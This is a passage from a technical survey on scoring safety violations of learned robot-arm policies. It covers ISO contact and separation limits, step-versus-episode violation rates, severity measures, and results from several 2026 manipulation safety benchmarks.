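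### Permitting contact instead

An arm that hands somebody a cup has to come within reach of their fingers. Power and force limiting allows contact within limits that ISO/TS 15066 bases on pain. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2017) traces these limits to a University of Mainz study that established pain thresholds for different parts of the body, using male and female volunteers of various ages, sizes and occupations.

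A force limit translates into a speed limit, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes. Treat the body part as a spring of stiffness $k$ that absorbs the energy of the impact. If $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the arm and the body part, the force stays below $F_{\max}$ as long as the speed at contact stays below

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}$$

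For example, suppose the force limit is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 75 newtons per millimeter, and the effective masses of the arm and hand are 4 kilograms and 0.6 kilograms. If the hand is free to recoil, the arm may strike it at up to 0.76 meters per second. If the hand is flat against the table, it can't recoil, so $\mu$ rises to the arm's 4 kilograms and the permissible speed drops to 0.27 meters per second. The standard therefore distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which the arm traps it.

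In their 2024 framework paper, Thumm and colleagues criticize the simpler methods in the final draft of ISO 10218:2025. The draft estimates the mass behind an impact as half the robot's total mass, and they cite work showing that this is wrong. Its reduced-speed mode treats any contact below 0.25 meters a second as safe, but a heavy arm can exceed the force limits at that speed. In one laboratory study they cite, sharp or edged objects also damaged clamped skin at levels the standard permits. In a follow-up, comparable injuries to an unclamped body part occurred only at 5 to 20 times the impact speed. Their own system therefore checks whether the arm could trap the person before setting the arm's speed limit.

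The Robot Report considers the approach suitable only for smaller, slower and lighter robots, and points out that even a light robot is hazardous if it carries something sharp. A force limit also doesn't prevent burns from a cup of scalding tea. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) adds that an arm that looks soft can still do harm through speed, stored elastic energy or a small contact area, and that any guarantee about contact depends on the models of contact and injury it uses.

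This method replaces the forbidden region around the hand with a speed limit. To find violations, a scorer needs to know the speed and shape of the nearest part of the arm, how much mass is behind it, and whether the hand can get away.

### From ISO/TS 15066 to ISO 10218:2025

Companies that installed robots had to combine two documents until the second part of ISO 10218:2025 absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the texts in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The formulas for the separation distance are now in a normative annex, so an installation must satisfy them to comply. The contact limits for 29 body regions are unchanged, but they are in an annex that is only informative, although the binding text refers to it. Installers that rely on force limiting must now measure contact forces and pressures, and specifically assess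 contact with the face and head. For separation monitoring, their instruction handbook must state stopping distances and the number of people involved.

*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* lists the four kinds of collaboration that the specification recognized: monitored stop, hand guiding, separation monitoring and force limiting. The new edition keeps the last three as collaborative methods. It places monitored standstill among its general safety functions, for which it also sets default reliability levels.

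ISO (2025) also drops the term "collaborative robot", explaining in its introduction that only an application can be validated as collaborative. Its definition of an application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot, so a manufacturer's assurance about a bare arm doesn't show that the arm is safe with a knife in its gripper. If a learned policy counts as the task program, as seems natural, then retraining the policy changes the application too.

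For walking speed, the 2025 edition cites the 2010 version of ISO 13855, and only the cited version of a dated reference applies. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 added separation distances that change with the situation, according to Drives and Controls. An installer who follows the newest version of each document may be mixing rules that ISO has not yet aligned.

IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that the EU listed both parts of the new edition as harmonized standards under its Machinery Directive on September 7, 2026. European authorities therefore presume that a machine built to these standards meets the directive's safety requirements, as far as the standards cover them.

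### When the person walks up to the arm

Suppose the arm has stopped, and a person walks up and rests a hand 20 centimeters from the gripper for five seconds. If the benchmark's keep-out zone extends half a meter from the hand, the clearance is minus 30 centimeters for 100 control steps, a quarter of the 400-step episode. All of those steps count as violations, even though the policy did nothing to cause them.

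Under separation monitoring they would not be violations at all. NIST's account of the method refers to contact between a person and a moving robot. Clara Vu of Veo Robotics, a company that applies the method commercially, explains in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* that it treats a moving robot as hazardous and a stationary one as safe. A counting rule based on this would record a violation only if the arm is moving and the gap is smaller than $S_p$ at its current speed. A third option is to count only contact with a moving arm. The three rules disagree even in simple situations, here with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and the braking rate used above:

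| Situation | Half-meter zone | Zone that depends on arm speed | Contact with moving arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm still, hand 0.2 m away | Violation | None | None |
| Person touches the stationary arm | Violation | None | None |
| Arm moving at 0.1 m/s, hand 0.45 m away | Violation | None | None |
| Arm moving at 0.5 m/s, hand 0.7 m away | None | Violation | None |
| Arm brushes the hand at 0.1 m/s | Violation | Violation | Violation |

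Of the situations without contact, the fourth is the most worrying, because a person who stepped forward at that moment could reach the arm before it stopped. Only the speed-dependent rule detects it.

That rule still needs an adjustment before a tester can use it to assign fault. Suppose a person walks toward an arm that is moving at 0.5 meters a second, and the arm starts its stop sequence as soon as the gap reaches 0.925 meters. It takes 0.4 seconds to come to rest. Throughout that time the arm is moving and the gap is smaller than the formula requires, so a simple step count records about eight violations, even though the stop went exactly as designed. The final gap is 0.16 meters, which is the allowance included in the formula. A fairer rule would treat the moment when the gap becomes too small as the trigger. The policy would be at fault only if the arm is still moving after the permitted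 reaction and stopping times, or if the arm itself created the shortfall by speeding up or turning toward the person.

A person can also move faster than the formula assumes. If somebody runs at the same arm at 3 meters a second and the arm starts to stop when they are 0.925 meters away, they reach it while it is still moving at about 0.2 meters a second. A safety report should include this contact, but the policy could not have prevented it by braking on time. The contact results from the walking speed the designer chose, so it makes sense to count such cases separately from the policy's failures instead of discarding them.

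A stationary arm should not always be scored as free of violations, either. It may have swung into the person's way and stopped there, be pressing their hand against the table, or be holding a knife. A motionless arm under a learned policy can also start moving at the next control step unless something else holds it still. The speed-dependent rule covers this last case, because any movement with a hand closer than 0.32 meters is a violation. For the others, the scorer has to check what the arm did before it stopped and what it is holding.

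Human-Robot Gym records safe and critical contact with the person separately, so a touch during a handover doesn't have to count as an accident. Its separation mode stops the arm before an imminent collision, and its handover mode slows the arm to 5 mm/s before any contact. The simulated people replay motion-capture recordings. Thumm and colleagues can make a recording wait until the robot finishes its part of the task, but the simulated person doesn't flinch or step aside. Some collisions in such a simulator would therefore not happen to someone watching the arm, and a startled real person might move in a way that no recording contains.

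### What a fixed radius leaves out

A fixed zone around a hand is easy to program and makes policies easy to compare, but its size is right for only one arm speed. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, half a meter is the protective separation distance for an arm moving at 0.16 meters a second. A faster arm might not stop in time, and a slower one would be penalized for movements that separation monitoring would allow. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, half a meter is less than the formula requires for any moving arm.

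If the simulated person also stays still, the test omits the largest term in the formula. Thumm, Trost and Althoff note that people barely move in two earlier simulators for care tasks, and that in a third, built for handovers, the hand stops moving once it has presented the object. The same question about how a hand's movement affects the score applies to the simulated hands in LIBERO-Safety. If the hand is motionless, a policy that takes a second to respond can score as well as one that takes a tenth of a second, provided both follow the same path.

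A tester who wants a fixed radius can at least derive it from the arm's top speed. For the cup moving at 250 millimeters a second, that gives 0.60 meters with the fast reaction. On an ordinary table, a zone of that size around a hand would cover most of the surface and make many tasks impossible. If the tester records the gap, both speeds and the measured stopping time at every step, others can later apply the speed-dependent rule to the same runs. They can also see whether a low violation count came from the policy keeping the arm away or from the person never moving.

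## Counting violations by step and by episode

A scorer that knows the clearance at every control step still has to reduce thousands of readings to a few numbers that people can compare. The usual starting point is a single bit per step. For step $t$ of episode $i$, let

$$I_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the state is outside the safety envelope} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For a plain keep-out zone, $I_{i,t}$ is 1 whenever the clearance $c_{i,t}$ is negative. Near a person, the scorer can apply the speed-dependent rule instead, and the rest of the counting stays the same.

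### Six measures from one recording

With $N$ episodes and $T_i$ steps in episode $i$, the per-step rate is the share of all steps in violation, and the per-episode rate is the share of episodes with at least one such step:

$$R_{\text{step}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_t I_{i,t}}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad R_{\text{ep}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_t I_{i,t}$$

The number of separate entries is the number of times the bit changes from 0 to 1:

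$$E_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} I_{i,t}\,(1 - I_{i,t-1}), \qquad I_{i,0} = 0$$

Setting $I_{i,0}$ to 0 counts a start inside the zone as one entry. The longest stay is the number of steps in the longest unbroken run of ones, multiplied by the step duration $\Delta t$.

The last two measures need the clearance itself. Write $d_{i,t} = \max(0, -c_{i,t})$ for the depth inside the zone. The deepest penetration $D_i$ and the penetration summed over time $P_i$ are

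$$D_i = \max_t d_{i,t}, \qquad P_i = \Delta t \sum_t d_{i,t}$$

Suppose the cup enters the zone around the vase for three steps, at depths of 4, 10 and 6 millimeters, moves out, and later returns for two steps at a depth of 2 millimeters. The episode has 400 steps of 50 milliseconds each.

| Measure | Value in this episode | What a tester learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step rate | 5 of 400 steps, or 1.25% | How much of the running time the arm spends in violation |
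| Per-episode rate | Adds one violating episode | How likely an attempt at the task is to include any violation |
| Separate entries | 2 | Whether the arm goes back in after leaving |
| Longest stay | 0.15 s | Whether the arm gets out quickly |
| Deepest penetration | 10 mm | How close the worst moment came to a collision |
| Summed penetration | 1.2 mm·s | How much depth and time add up to together |

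Published definitions of the per-step rate differ in how they average. The formula above pools all the steps, while *SafeManip* calculates the share of violating steps in each episode and then averages those shares. If one episode has 50 violating steps out of 100 and another has none out of 400, pooling gives 10% and averaging gives 25%. The difference matters most when episodes end early.

Li and colleagues describe a widely used collision rate that divides the number of collision events in an episode by the number of steps, then averages over episodes. It is easy to mistake for a per-step rate, but a ten-second collision counts as one event, the same as a tap. They point out that the measure also ignores severity.

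Idle time changes any per-step violation rate. If an arm finishes its task in 160 steps and spends 8 of them inside the zone, its rate is 5%. If the recording continues to step 400 while the arm stands still outside the zone, the rate falls to 2%, even though the arm moved in the same way.

### Many brief entries or one long stay

Two hypothetical policies show how much the measures can disagree. Each runs for 100 episodes of 400 steps. Policy A enters the zone in 20 episodes, for two steps each time, at a depth of 10 millimeters. Policy B spends all 400 steps of one episode inside the zone, at a depth of 2 millimeters, and stays out of it in the other 99.

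| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step rate | 0.1% (40 of 40,000) | 1% (400 of 40,000) |
| Per-episode rate | 20% | 1% |
| Separate entries | 20 | 1 |
| Longest stay | 0.1 s | 20 s |
| Deepest penetration | 10 mm | 2 mm |
| Summed penetration, all episodes | 20 mm·s | 40 mm·s |

Policy A's violation rate is ten times lower than policy B's per step but twenty times higher per episode. Both calculations are correct, and which rate to use depends on how the harm happens. If a single touch can break the vase, the relevant measures are how many episodes include an entry and how deep the arm goes, and policy A is worse on both. If the zone surrounds a candle and the arm is carrying a plastic cup, the time spent in the zone matters, because a tenth of a second does no damage but 20 seconds may melt the cup.

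The two policies also need different repairs. Policy A seems to clip the keep-out zone routinely. Policy B may have a single fault, such as freezing in one scene, and a tester would want to watch that episode before concluding anything from the 1%.

### Why one rate does not convert into the other

A tester who has only a per-step rate $p$ might try to work out the per-episode rate as the chance of at least one violation in $T$ steps:

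$$R_{\text{ep}} \overset{?}{=} 1 - (1-p)^T$$

For policy A, with $p = 0.001$ and $T = 400$, this gives 33% instead of 20%. For policy B, with $p = 0.01$, it gives 98% instead of 1%.

Violating steps come in runs, because an arm that is inside the zone now will probably still be inside 50 milliseconds later. They also cluster by scene. The arm may enter the zone every time if the vase stands directly on the policy's usual route, and may never enter if it stands elsewhere. The formula doesn't account for either pattern, because it treats every step as an independent draw with the same probability.

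For episodes of equal length, the correct relation needs a third number, the average share of steps in violation among the episodes that have any. Call it $m$. Then

$$R_{\text{step}} = R_{\text{ep}} \times m$$

Policy A has $m = 0.5\%$ and policy B has $m = 100\%$. Without $m$, the per-step rate only limits the per-episode rate to a range:

$$R_{\text{step}} \le R_{\text{ep}} \le \min(1,\; T \times R_{\text{step}})$$

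Policy B's per-step rate of 1% is consistent with violations in anywhere from 1% to 100% of episodes, so the per-step rate is almost useless for estimating how many episodes were affected.

Counting entries instead of steps removes the error caused by long stays. If entries occurred independently at an average of $\lambda$ per episode, the share of episodes with at least one would be $1 - e^{-\lambda}$. That gives 18% for policy A and 1% for policy B, close to the true figures. But entries also cluster within episodes. In SafeManip's kitchen tasks, episodes with an unsafe contact averaged 3.1 to 4.5 such contacts, depending on the policy, whereas most other kinds of violation occurred only once. If policy A entered four times in each of its 20 bad episodes, $\lambda$ would be 0.8 and the formula would give 55%, although the true rate would still be 20%.

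Publishing both the per-step and per-episode rates is simpler. Both take seconds to compute from the step-by-step record, and a reader who has only one can't work out the other.

### What a recording can leave out

**Stopping at the first violation.** Some benchmarks, such as LIBERO-Safety (Cui et al.), end an episode as soon as the arm breaks a rule. This doesn't change the per-episode rate, but every stay in the zone then lasts one step, and depth is measured only at that step. Under this rule, policy A would have 20 violating steps and policy B one, so the per-step rate would now favor policy B.

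A scoring program can also miss later violations, even if the arm keeps moving after the first one. SafeManip translates each safety rule into a small state machine. Without a reset, the machine stays in its "violated" state once the rule is broken and can't register a recovery or a second violation. SafeManip therefore gives each rule a recovery condition that resets the machine, so it can count repeated contacts.

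**Flicker at the boundary.** Counting entries can inflate the total when an arm hovers at the edge of a zone. If the clearance alternates between plus and minus 1 millimeter at every step for one second, a scorer running at 20 steps a second records ten entries. A tester can merge entries separated by less than a set time, such as a fifth of a second, but should publish that threshold because the count depends on it.

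A scorer that reads the arm's position 20 times a second can miss a brief violation, because an arm moving at 1 meter a second travels 5 centimeters between readings. Suppose a flat keep-out zone 2 centimeters thick separates the arm's side of the table from the person's. A fingertip crossing it at that speed is inside for 20 milliseconds, so the scorer has only a 40% chance of recording the violation. A cup 9 centimeters wide, carried at the same speed, overlaps the zone for 11 centimeters of travel, so at least two readings fall within the violation.

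Crossings of thick zones are less likely to go unrecorded. The zone around the vase is 22 centimeters across. A point that passes through it in a straight line can go unrecorded only if its path inside the zone is shorter than 5 centimeters, in which case it goes no more than 3 millimeters deep.

The recorded clearances also show where to look more closely. If no monitored part moves faster than $v$ and the zone is still, the clearance between two neighboring readings can't fall below

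$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(c_t + c_{t+1} - v\,\Delta t\right)$$

An arm moving at 1 meter a second can't have entered the zone between two consecutive distance readings that add up to at least 5 centimeters. For other pairs, the scorer can check each of the simulator's physics steps between the readings. With 2-millisecond steps, the arm moves 2 millimeters between checks.

**Missing and non-finite readings.** Computers represent an undefined result as NaN ("not a number"), and an ordinary test of whether NaN is less than or greater than a number returns false. A scorer that records a violation only when the clearance is less than zero will therefore mark a NaN as safe. DAM's *Adversarial Testing*, a documentation page for software that checks a policy's commands before they reach the robot, reports this fault in five of the software's checks, including the one for keep-out zones. The developers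 changed all five to count any non-finite input as a violation. Marking a step safe only if the clearance is zero or more would catch NaN but still pass a reading of positive infinity, so the scorer should explicitly check that the clearance is finite.

Software that controls a real arm should treat a missing reading as dangerous. For a tester measuring a rate, reporting a range is more informative. If the hand tracker drops out in 3 of policy A's 80 clean episodes, the per-episode rate lies between 20% and 23%. Deleting those three episodes is risky because a camera is likely to lose sight of a hand when the arm is in front of it, which is also when the clearance tends to be small.

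### SafeVLA-Bench

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured frequency, severity and duration from the same recordings. They used two established sets of simulated tasks: LIBERO, in which a Franka arm works at a table, and RoboCasa-365, which is set in kitchens. They left the tasks and success checks unchanged, logged forces, positions and torques as the policies ran, and scored safety afterward. Eighteen policies ran 800 episodes each on LIBERO, and nine ran 900 each on RoboCasa-365.

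The benchmark has eight safety conditions. Three set a 200-newton limit on contact force between the arm and furniture, between the held object and furniture, and between any two objects. Four others limit the movement of bystander objects to 5 millimeters, the tilt of a carried object to 15 degrees, its downward slip in the gripper to 2 centimeters, and the torque at any joint to 87 newton-meters. The last forbids the arm from touching itself. None of these conditions is a keep-out zone with a margin, so a near miss does not count as a violation.

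The scoring nevertheless works much as it would with clearance. For a force $F(t)$ and a limit of 200 newtons, the score for the episode is the smallest margin at any step:

$$\rho = \min_t \,\big(200 - F(t)\big)$$

A negative $\rho$ means the arm broke the limit at least once, which makes the whole episode unsafe. If clearance replaced $200 - F(t)$, $\rho$ would be the smallest clearance in the episode, and when negative, its absolute value would be the maximum penetration depth.

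The conditions that apply depend on the task. Putting a wine bottle into a rack requires tilting it by about 60 degrees, so a 15-degree limit would mark every success as a violation. Fan and colleagues tag each task by what it involves, and each condition has a rule for which tags switch it on or off. For example, the displacement limit doesn't apply to opening a drawer, and the tilt limit doesn't apply to an empty bowl. Each task has between three and seven active conditions. If the simulator doesn't supply a signal that a condition needs, the condition is treated as inactive rather than satisfied, so that a policy isn't credited with safety that nobody measured.

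Some exemptions are broader than the task requires. One LIBERO task is to turn on a stove and then put a moka pot on it. Because turning the knob moves part of the stove, the displacement limit is off for the whole episode, including while the arm carries the pot past other objects. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss violations.

**The severity index.** A force of 201 newtons and one of 500 newtons both break the limit, and a count of unsafe episodes treats them alike. The Violation Severity Index grades them. With a limit $\tau$ and a second value $s$ that marks a clearly severe violation, the severity of one broken condition is

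$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0, -\rho)}{|s - \tau|}\right)$$

For contact force, $s$ is 400 newtons, so 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 newtons scores 0.5, and 400 newtons or more scores 1. Contact between parts of the arm always scores 1 because it has no natural scale. An episode gets the score of its worst condition, and the index is the average over all episodes, including safe ones, which score 0.

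The same formula would suit a keep-out zone. If the limit is the edge of a 5-centimeter zone around the vase and the severe value is touching the vase, an intrusion of 2 centimeters scores 0.4. A gentle touch and a crash would both score 1. Fan and colleagues point out that a score of 0.5 doesn't represent the same amount of harm for a tilted cup as for a hard knock.

On LIBERO, 15 of the 18 policies succeeded in more than 90% of episodes, but they broke at least one safety condition in 18% to 28% of episodes. VLA-Adapter was the safest, with 18% of episodes unsafe and a success rate of 97.6%. On RoboCasa-365, between 47% and 59% of episodes were unsafe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate there, 81.9%, but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

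Some of this reflects the tasks rather than the policies. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy broke a condition. In 26 of the 58 tasks, even the safest policy had some unsafe successes. Safe solutions to these tasks may still exist, but the designers should check the conditions before anyone attributes the violations to the policy. The starting scene was a much smaller problem, with only 17 of the 22,500 episodes already in violation at the first step.

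Frequency and severity gave different rankings. On RoboCasa-365, $\pi_0$ had the fewest unsafe successes but the worst severity index, 0.318, against 0.195 for its successor $\pi_{0.5}$. This could be partly because the index also includes failed episodes, and $\pi_0$ failed about two thirds of the time. But dividing each index by the share of unsafe episodes gives an average severity of 0.57 for $\pi_0$ and 0.40 for $\pi_{0.5}$, so $\pi_0$'s unsafe episodes were also more severe on average.

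**How long violations lasted.** Fan and colleagues reconstructed every violation step by step, at 20 steps per second. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for LIBERO and the second is for RoboCasa-365. The last two columns give medians for only the episodes that violated the condition.

| Condition broken | Share of episodes where it applied | Share of steps in violation | Longest unbroken stretch |
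|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact force above 200 N | 12.2% / 40.3% | 0.8% / 1.6% | 1 / 4 steps |
| Bystander object moved over 5 mm | 9.7% / 4.7% | 31.1% / 19.6% | 42 / 47 steps |
| Carried object tilted over 15° | 13.4% / 46.9% | 7.1% / 17.0% | 24 / 57 steps |
| Arm touched itself | 1.9% / 3.6% | 5.4% / 2.4% | 20 / 8 steps |

Excessive forces usually lasted less than a quarter of a second, while displaced objects stayed displaced for about two seconds or more. The duration of a displacement is a poor measure of harm, because an object pushed 6 millimeters early in an episode remains in violation until the end unless something moves it back. The number of steps in violation therefore mostly reflects when the push happened. A per-step rate that combined the two conditions would mostly measure displacement and barely reflect excessive forces.

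The displacement figures also show that the independence formula greatly overestimates the per-episode rate on real recordings. On LIBERO, an object was displaced in 9.7% of the episodes where the condition applied, and half of those episodes spent at least 31.1% of their steps in violation. The per-step rate averaged over all episodes where the condition applied must therefore be at least 1.5%. For an episode of 100 steps, the formula converts this to a per-episode rate of 78%, about eight times the measured rate.

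Violation counts depend on how long a violation must last to be counted. When Fan and colleagues required force violations to last at least two steps, the count fell by 64% on LIBERO and 30% on RoboCasa-365. Across the 15 successful LIBERO policies, the share of unsafe episodes fell from 18–28% to 10–22%. A minimum duration can filter out simulator noise, but it can also exclude real blows, which can be over within 50 milliseconds. In the invented example, a two-step minimum would leave policy A's rate at 20%, and a three-step minimum would reduce it to zero.

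Changing the force limit had a similarly large effect. With a limit of 100 newtons, the average share of safe episodes on LIBERO fell from 78.1% to 60.9%, and with 500 newtons it rose to 87.0%. The rates changed more than the rankings did, so "18–28% unsafe" describes these policies under these limits, not a general probability of harm. The simulator adds further uncertainty because it resolves contact once per physics step, which smooths out brief peaks in force.

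Fan and colleagues also ran a small test on a real, low-cost arm without force sensors. An author watched the videos and checked for displaced objects and slipping grasps. Of 40 attempts, 26 succeeded, but 4 of those were unsafe. In those 4, the object slipped or fell early but still landed in the box.

The safety labels were also useful for training. From 1,600 episodes of $\pi_{0.5}$ on one LIBERO suite, the team built 607 pairs of successful runs with the same starting scene, one safe and one unsafe, and trained the policy to prefer the safe one. A success score could not have guided this training, because both runs in every pair had succeeded. The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% across three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

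### Dividing by episodes, successes or opportunities

The choice of denominator changes how two RoboCasa-365 policies compare in Fan and colleagues' results. GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 completed the task unsafely in 20.0% of its episodes, and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 did so in 37.7%. But Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also succeeded far more often, so the unsafe share of successes was almost identical, at 46.4% for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 and 46.0% for Xiaomi-Robotics-1. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 also completed the task safely in 44.2% of all its episodes, compared with 23.1% for GigaWorld-Policy-0.1.

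Luo and colleagues use the last of these, the safe success rate, as their main measure because a policy can't improve it by doing nothing. A plain violation rate can look good if the policy rarely moves or fails before it reaches the hazard. An unsafe success rate can also mislead, because it leaves out violations in failed episodes. OpenVLA-7B had the lowest unsafe success rate on LIBERO, 10.8% of episodes, but it failed in 30.6% of episodes. Its total share of unsafe episodes was 22.6%, well within the range of the more successful policies. Across all 18 LIBERO policies and four of the nine on RoboCasa-365, policies broke a condition in 58% of failed episodes and 22% of successful ones.

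Dividing violations by the number of times the arm could have broken the rule gives a fairer comparison of caution. Suppose one policy gets the cup as far as the vase in 40 of 100 episodes and enters the zone in 8 of them. Another reaches the vase in all 100 episodes and enters the zone in 15. The first looks safer per episode, at 8% against 15%, but it is more dangerous when it reaches the vase, at 20% against 15%. SafeManip uses this kind of rate, dividing violations by the number of events that trigger a rule.

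Peng and colleagues use a simpler version that leaves out episodes in which the robot never engages with a task object. They also measure the time to a violation from the first engagement rather than the start of the episode, because otherwise a policy that was slow to begin would seem to stay safe for longer. Fan and colleagues checked whether inactivity had inflated their safety scores and found that it made little difference. Leaving out episodes without any contact changed no policy's score on any set of tasks by more than 3.8 percentage points.

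Engagement is still only a rough measure of the opportunity to commit a violation. An arm that touches the cup and immediately drops it has engaged with the task without coming near the vase. The tester could define an opportunity as any approach to within, say, 20 centimeters of the keep-out zone's edge, and publish the number of approaches alongside the number of violations.

### Adding up depth and cost over time

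The severity index records only the worst moment of an episode and ignores how long the violation lasted. Sirigiri, Zhi and Ramos (2026), in *BayesFP*, steer an existing policy around obstacles that were absent from its training. In part of their evaluation, they account for duration by measuring how deep the end-effector is inside the obstacle at every 0.05-second step and adding up the depths over each episode. The total, averaged over 50 episodes, fell as they strengthened the steering.

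Summed penetration doesn't separate depth from time. Intruding 20 millimeters for 2 steps and 1 millimeter for 40 steps both add up to 40 millimeters. With a severe value of 50 millimeters, the severity index would be 0.4 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Sirigiri and colleagues steer the arm using points on several links and add a margin, which is 2 centimeters in the experiments with a cylindrical obstacle. Their summed penetration uses only the end-effector's position and no margin, so an elbow inside the obstacle adds nothing to it.

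Their main results put two different measures in the same column. They report collisions per episode for two policies but per time step for $\pi_{0.5}$, because it collided so often on unfamiliar tasks. Without steering, one of the first two policies has a rate of 94% on a two-arm task and $\pi_{0.5}$ has a rate of 4.7% on a food-packing task, but these numbers can't be compared. If the food-packing episodes were all the same length, collisions in 4.7% of steps could mean that anywhere from 4.7% to 100% of episodes had a collision.

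When the task was to take mugs off a shelf, steering raised $\pi_{0.5}$'s collision rate from 1.1% to 9.9% of time steps and its success rate from zero to 10%. One plausible reason for the rise in collisions is that the unsteered arm seldom reached into the shelf, where most of the opportunities for a collision were.

Summing over time is also the standard way to express safety when a policy learns by trial and error. Constrained reinforcement learning rests on the constrained Markov decision process, which extends the usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions by adding costs with limits. If $k_t$ is the cost at step $t$, the policy must earn as much reward as it can while keeping

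$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t k_t\right] \le \ell$$

Here $\ell$ is the limit, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over episodes, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. $J$ is a discounted count of violating steps if the cost is the violation bit, and a discounted sum of penetration depths if the cost is depth. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a violation at step 300 has only 5% of the weight of one at the start, even though it can break the vase just as easily.

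Because the limit applies to an average, it can permit an episode with many violations. Without the discount, policy A averages 0.4 violating steps per episode and policy B averages 4. Policy B exceeds a limit of 1 but meets a limit of 5, even though it spent one entire episode inside the zone.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm using a variant that limits the probability of a violation at any step. During training, a violation can cut off all future reward, and larger violations are more likely to do so. For most limits they capped that chance at 25%, so the policy may still accept a small violation if the task reward is large enough. They describe these limits as strong preferences rather than guarantees. A per-step probability also doesn't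 show whether violations are clustered. If episodes last 400 steps, a policy that spends one episode in a hundred entirely inside the zone has the same 1% rate as one that spends four steps of every episode there.

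## Violation rates of current policies without an adversary

Four simulated benchmarks from 2026 measured how often learned policies break safety rules without an adversary. SafeStage, LIBERO-Safety and ManiGuard use scenes built around particular hazards, while SafeManip adds safety checks to existing kitchen and tabletop tasks.

| Benchmark | Scenes | Policies | Episodes | What counts as a violation |
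|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeStage, Luo and colleagues | 97 tasks, each built around one hazard | 4 | 2,910 per policy and prompt | Breaking the task's one safety condition |
| LIBERO-Safety, Cui and colleagues | 30 tasks with obstacles or a simulated hand | 8 | 150 per policy, suite and difficulty level | Contact with a protected object, or too much gripper force |
| *SafeManip* | 50 kitchen tasks and 40 tabletop tasks | 5 in kitchens, 7 on tabletops | 2,500 and 2,000 per policy | Breaking any applicable rule on contact, grasping, release, hygiene and so on |
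| ManiGuard, Peng and colleagues | 200 household tasks, each in five versions | 3 as released, 4 fine-tuned | 3,000 per policy | Dropping or toppling objects, or doing steps in an unsafe order |

Some SafeStage tasks include a forbidden volume or a minimum clearance. The other three benchmarks mostly score contacts and what happens to objects, so their rates leave out near misses.

### Unsafe successes in SafeStage

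Luo and colleagues group their tasks by when safety should first change what the robot does. In 27 tasks the hazard is present from the start, like the bottle standing on the coffee can, and the policy violates the condition if it moves the can before dealing with the bottle. Another 40 concern the movement itself, such as carrying an apple past a stack of cans. The last 30 concern what the robot leaves behind. After one of these tasks succeeds, the simulator runs for five more seconds with the arm held still so the scorer can detect, for example, a bottle sliding off a shelf.

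The evaluation covered $\pi_{0.5}$, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, and two policies that also predict how the scene will change, DreamZero and Cosmos3 Nano. None was trained on these tasks. Each policy attempted every task 30 times per version of the instruction, ten times in each of three fixed scenes. With the plain instruction, the policies completed the task in 33.7% of episodes but did so safely in only 9.8%, so about 71% of the successes were unsafe.

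Across all episodes, including failed ones, 69.7% contained a violation. The rate was 91.8% for hazards present at the start, 67.9% for hazards during the movement, and 52.1% for hazards left at the end. Every task was designed to have a direct but unsafe way to reach the goal, so these rates don't estimate how often an ordinary kitchen task would produce a violation.

To check the scoring program, Luo and colleagues had people judge 240 videos without seeing the program's results. The reviewers agreed with 95.8% of the violations the program reported, and the program flagged 98.8% of the episodes they considered unsafe. If those error rates held across all episodes, the true violation rate would be about 68% instead of 70%. But reviewers can miss a brief touch or a small gap on video, so their labels are imperfect too.

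*SafeManip* reports a similar check on recordings of human operators. A reviewer confirmed all 81 violations that its monitor found and all 19 of its verdicts that a rule had been kept. This is good evidence against false alarms but weak evidence about missed violations. The result also depends on how long an unwanted contact may last before it counts as a violation. Doubling that limit from one second to two reduced agreement with the reviewer from 100% to 75%.

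### Telling the policy about the hazard

One remedy is to mention the danger in the instruction. Luo and colleagues first tried a general request to work safely, which changed almost nothing. They then tried describing the specific hazard. For the coffee can, they told the robot that the can was supporting the bottle and that it should move the bottle first.

On the 40 tasks about movement, naming the hazard in the instruction raised the violation rate from 67.9% to 77.9%. Success fell from 34.8% to 23.4%, and safe success from 17.1% to 9.2%. The extra failures explain only part of the rise in violations. With the plain instruction, 77% of failed episodes and 51% of successful ones contained a violation. If those two rates had stayed the same, the extra failures would have raised the overall rate to about 71%. But both rates also rose, to 83% for failed episodes and 61% for successful ones.

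Violations remaining at the end of a task fell from 52.1% to 45.7%. But safe success on those tasks also fell, from 5.6% to 4.3%, so the policies had not become better at finishing safely.

*SafeManip* reports that longer safety instructions hurt the performance of a fine-tuned GR00T N1.5 on kitchen tasks. A short request for caution cut success from 43.9% to 26.4%, and a detailed list of rules cut it to 6.9%. The violation rate fell from 71.8% to 69.4% with the short request and to 65.1% with the list. Elsewhere, the paper gives the same policy a success rate of 54.7% and violations in 35.5% of episodes, so the differences between prompts are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

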